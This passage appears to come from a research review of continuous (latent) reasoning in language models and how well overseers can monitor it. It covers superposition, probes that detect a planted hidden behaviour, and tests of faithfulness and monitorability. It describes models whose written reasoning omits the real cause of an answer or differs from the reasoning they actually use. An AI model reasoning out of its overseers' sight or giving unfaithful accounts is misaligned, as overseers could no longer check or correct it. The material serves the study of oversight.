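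Models can learn to hold several options at once, though. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes a transformer in which one continuous thought stores every branch of a search. It reports that small models learn to do this from examples showing only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains why this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer, where training limits the model's preference for any one branch, so plausible branches get similar weights. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues confirmed the effect in small models trained from scratch. The models' continuous thoughts gave most weight to the correct next step and substantial weight to its neighbours, and removing these thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

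Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 coordinates reached 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 coordinates reached 72.4%. The deeper model got almost the same score without its thoughts.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern models trained differently. Reading only the top token is a fair approximation for a pretrained model running Soft Thinking, though small differences can accumulate over a long chain. It would miss real alternatives in a model trained from scratch on continuous thoughts. The approximation may also get worse as developers train large models on mixtures, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) does with reinforcement learning, because that training could reward a model for using the other tokens in the mixture.

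### What readable tokens secure

Continuous reasoning can also be read without looking up the nearest tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can reconstruct written steps from the vectors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied two models and found that they could almost always solve logic problems without their continuous thoughts. Where the thoughts were necessary, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning for 65–93% of correct answers. When they searched for a reasoning trace without using the expected one, they found one for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer is most likely to need explained.

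Probes can also detect a specific danger. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Ramjee on a Coconut-style model with a planted hidden behaviour. A probe on the continuous thoughts detected the misaligned reasoning even when the model's answer looked harmless. Such a probe requires examples of the behaviour, whereas a person reading text may notice something nobody anticipated.

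Two tests help establish whether a reading is accurate. The first removes the thoughts to see whether the answer depends on them. The second replaces each vector with the embedding of its nearest token and lets the model continue, to see whether the words are enough. If the answer stays the same on many problems, the words capture most of what mattered. A changed answer is harder to interpret for Coconut, because it was never trained with token embeddings in those positions.

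In ordinary written reasoning, the embedding fed back into the model is exactly that of the token on the page. This limits how much the model can compute without writing it down. Attention also carries unseen information from earlier positions to later ones, but each transfer moves it up at least one layer. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must therefore go back to the first layer, and in an ordinary model only the chosen token can carry results there.

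The tokens may still reveal very little. In Hao and colleagues' control experiment, the model reasoned with identical pause tokens and answered 96.6% of ProsQA questions correctly. An overseer could read every token exactly as the model received it and learn nothing about how it reached the answer. A fluent explanation can also fail to show this, since a model may write down one line of reasoning and use another.

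*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* distinguishes *faithfulness*, whether the reasoning reflects the actual causes of a decision, from *monitorability*, whether an observer can detect a particular property from the model's output. Hints can test both. The overseer adds a hint towards a wrong answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match it. If it does and the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has omitted a cause of the answer. An observer may still be able to detect the model's reliance on the hint from something else in the output, such as a calculation that doesn't lead to the stated answer.
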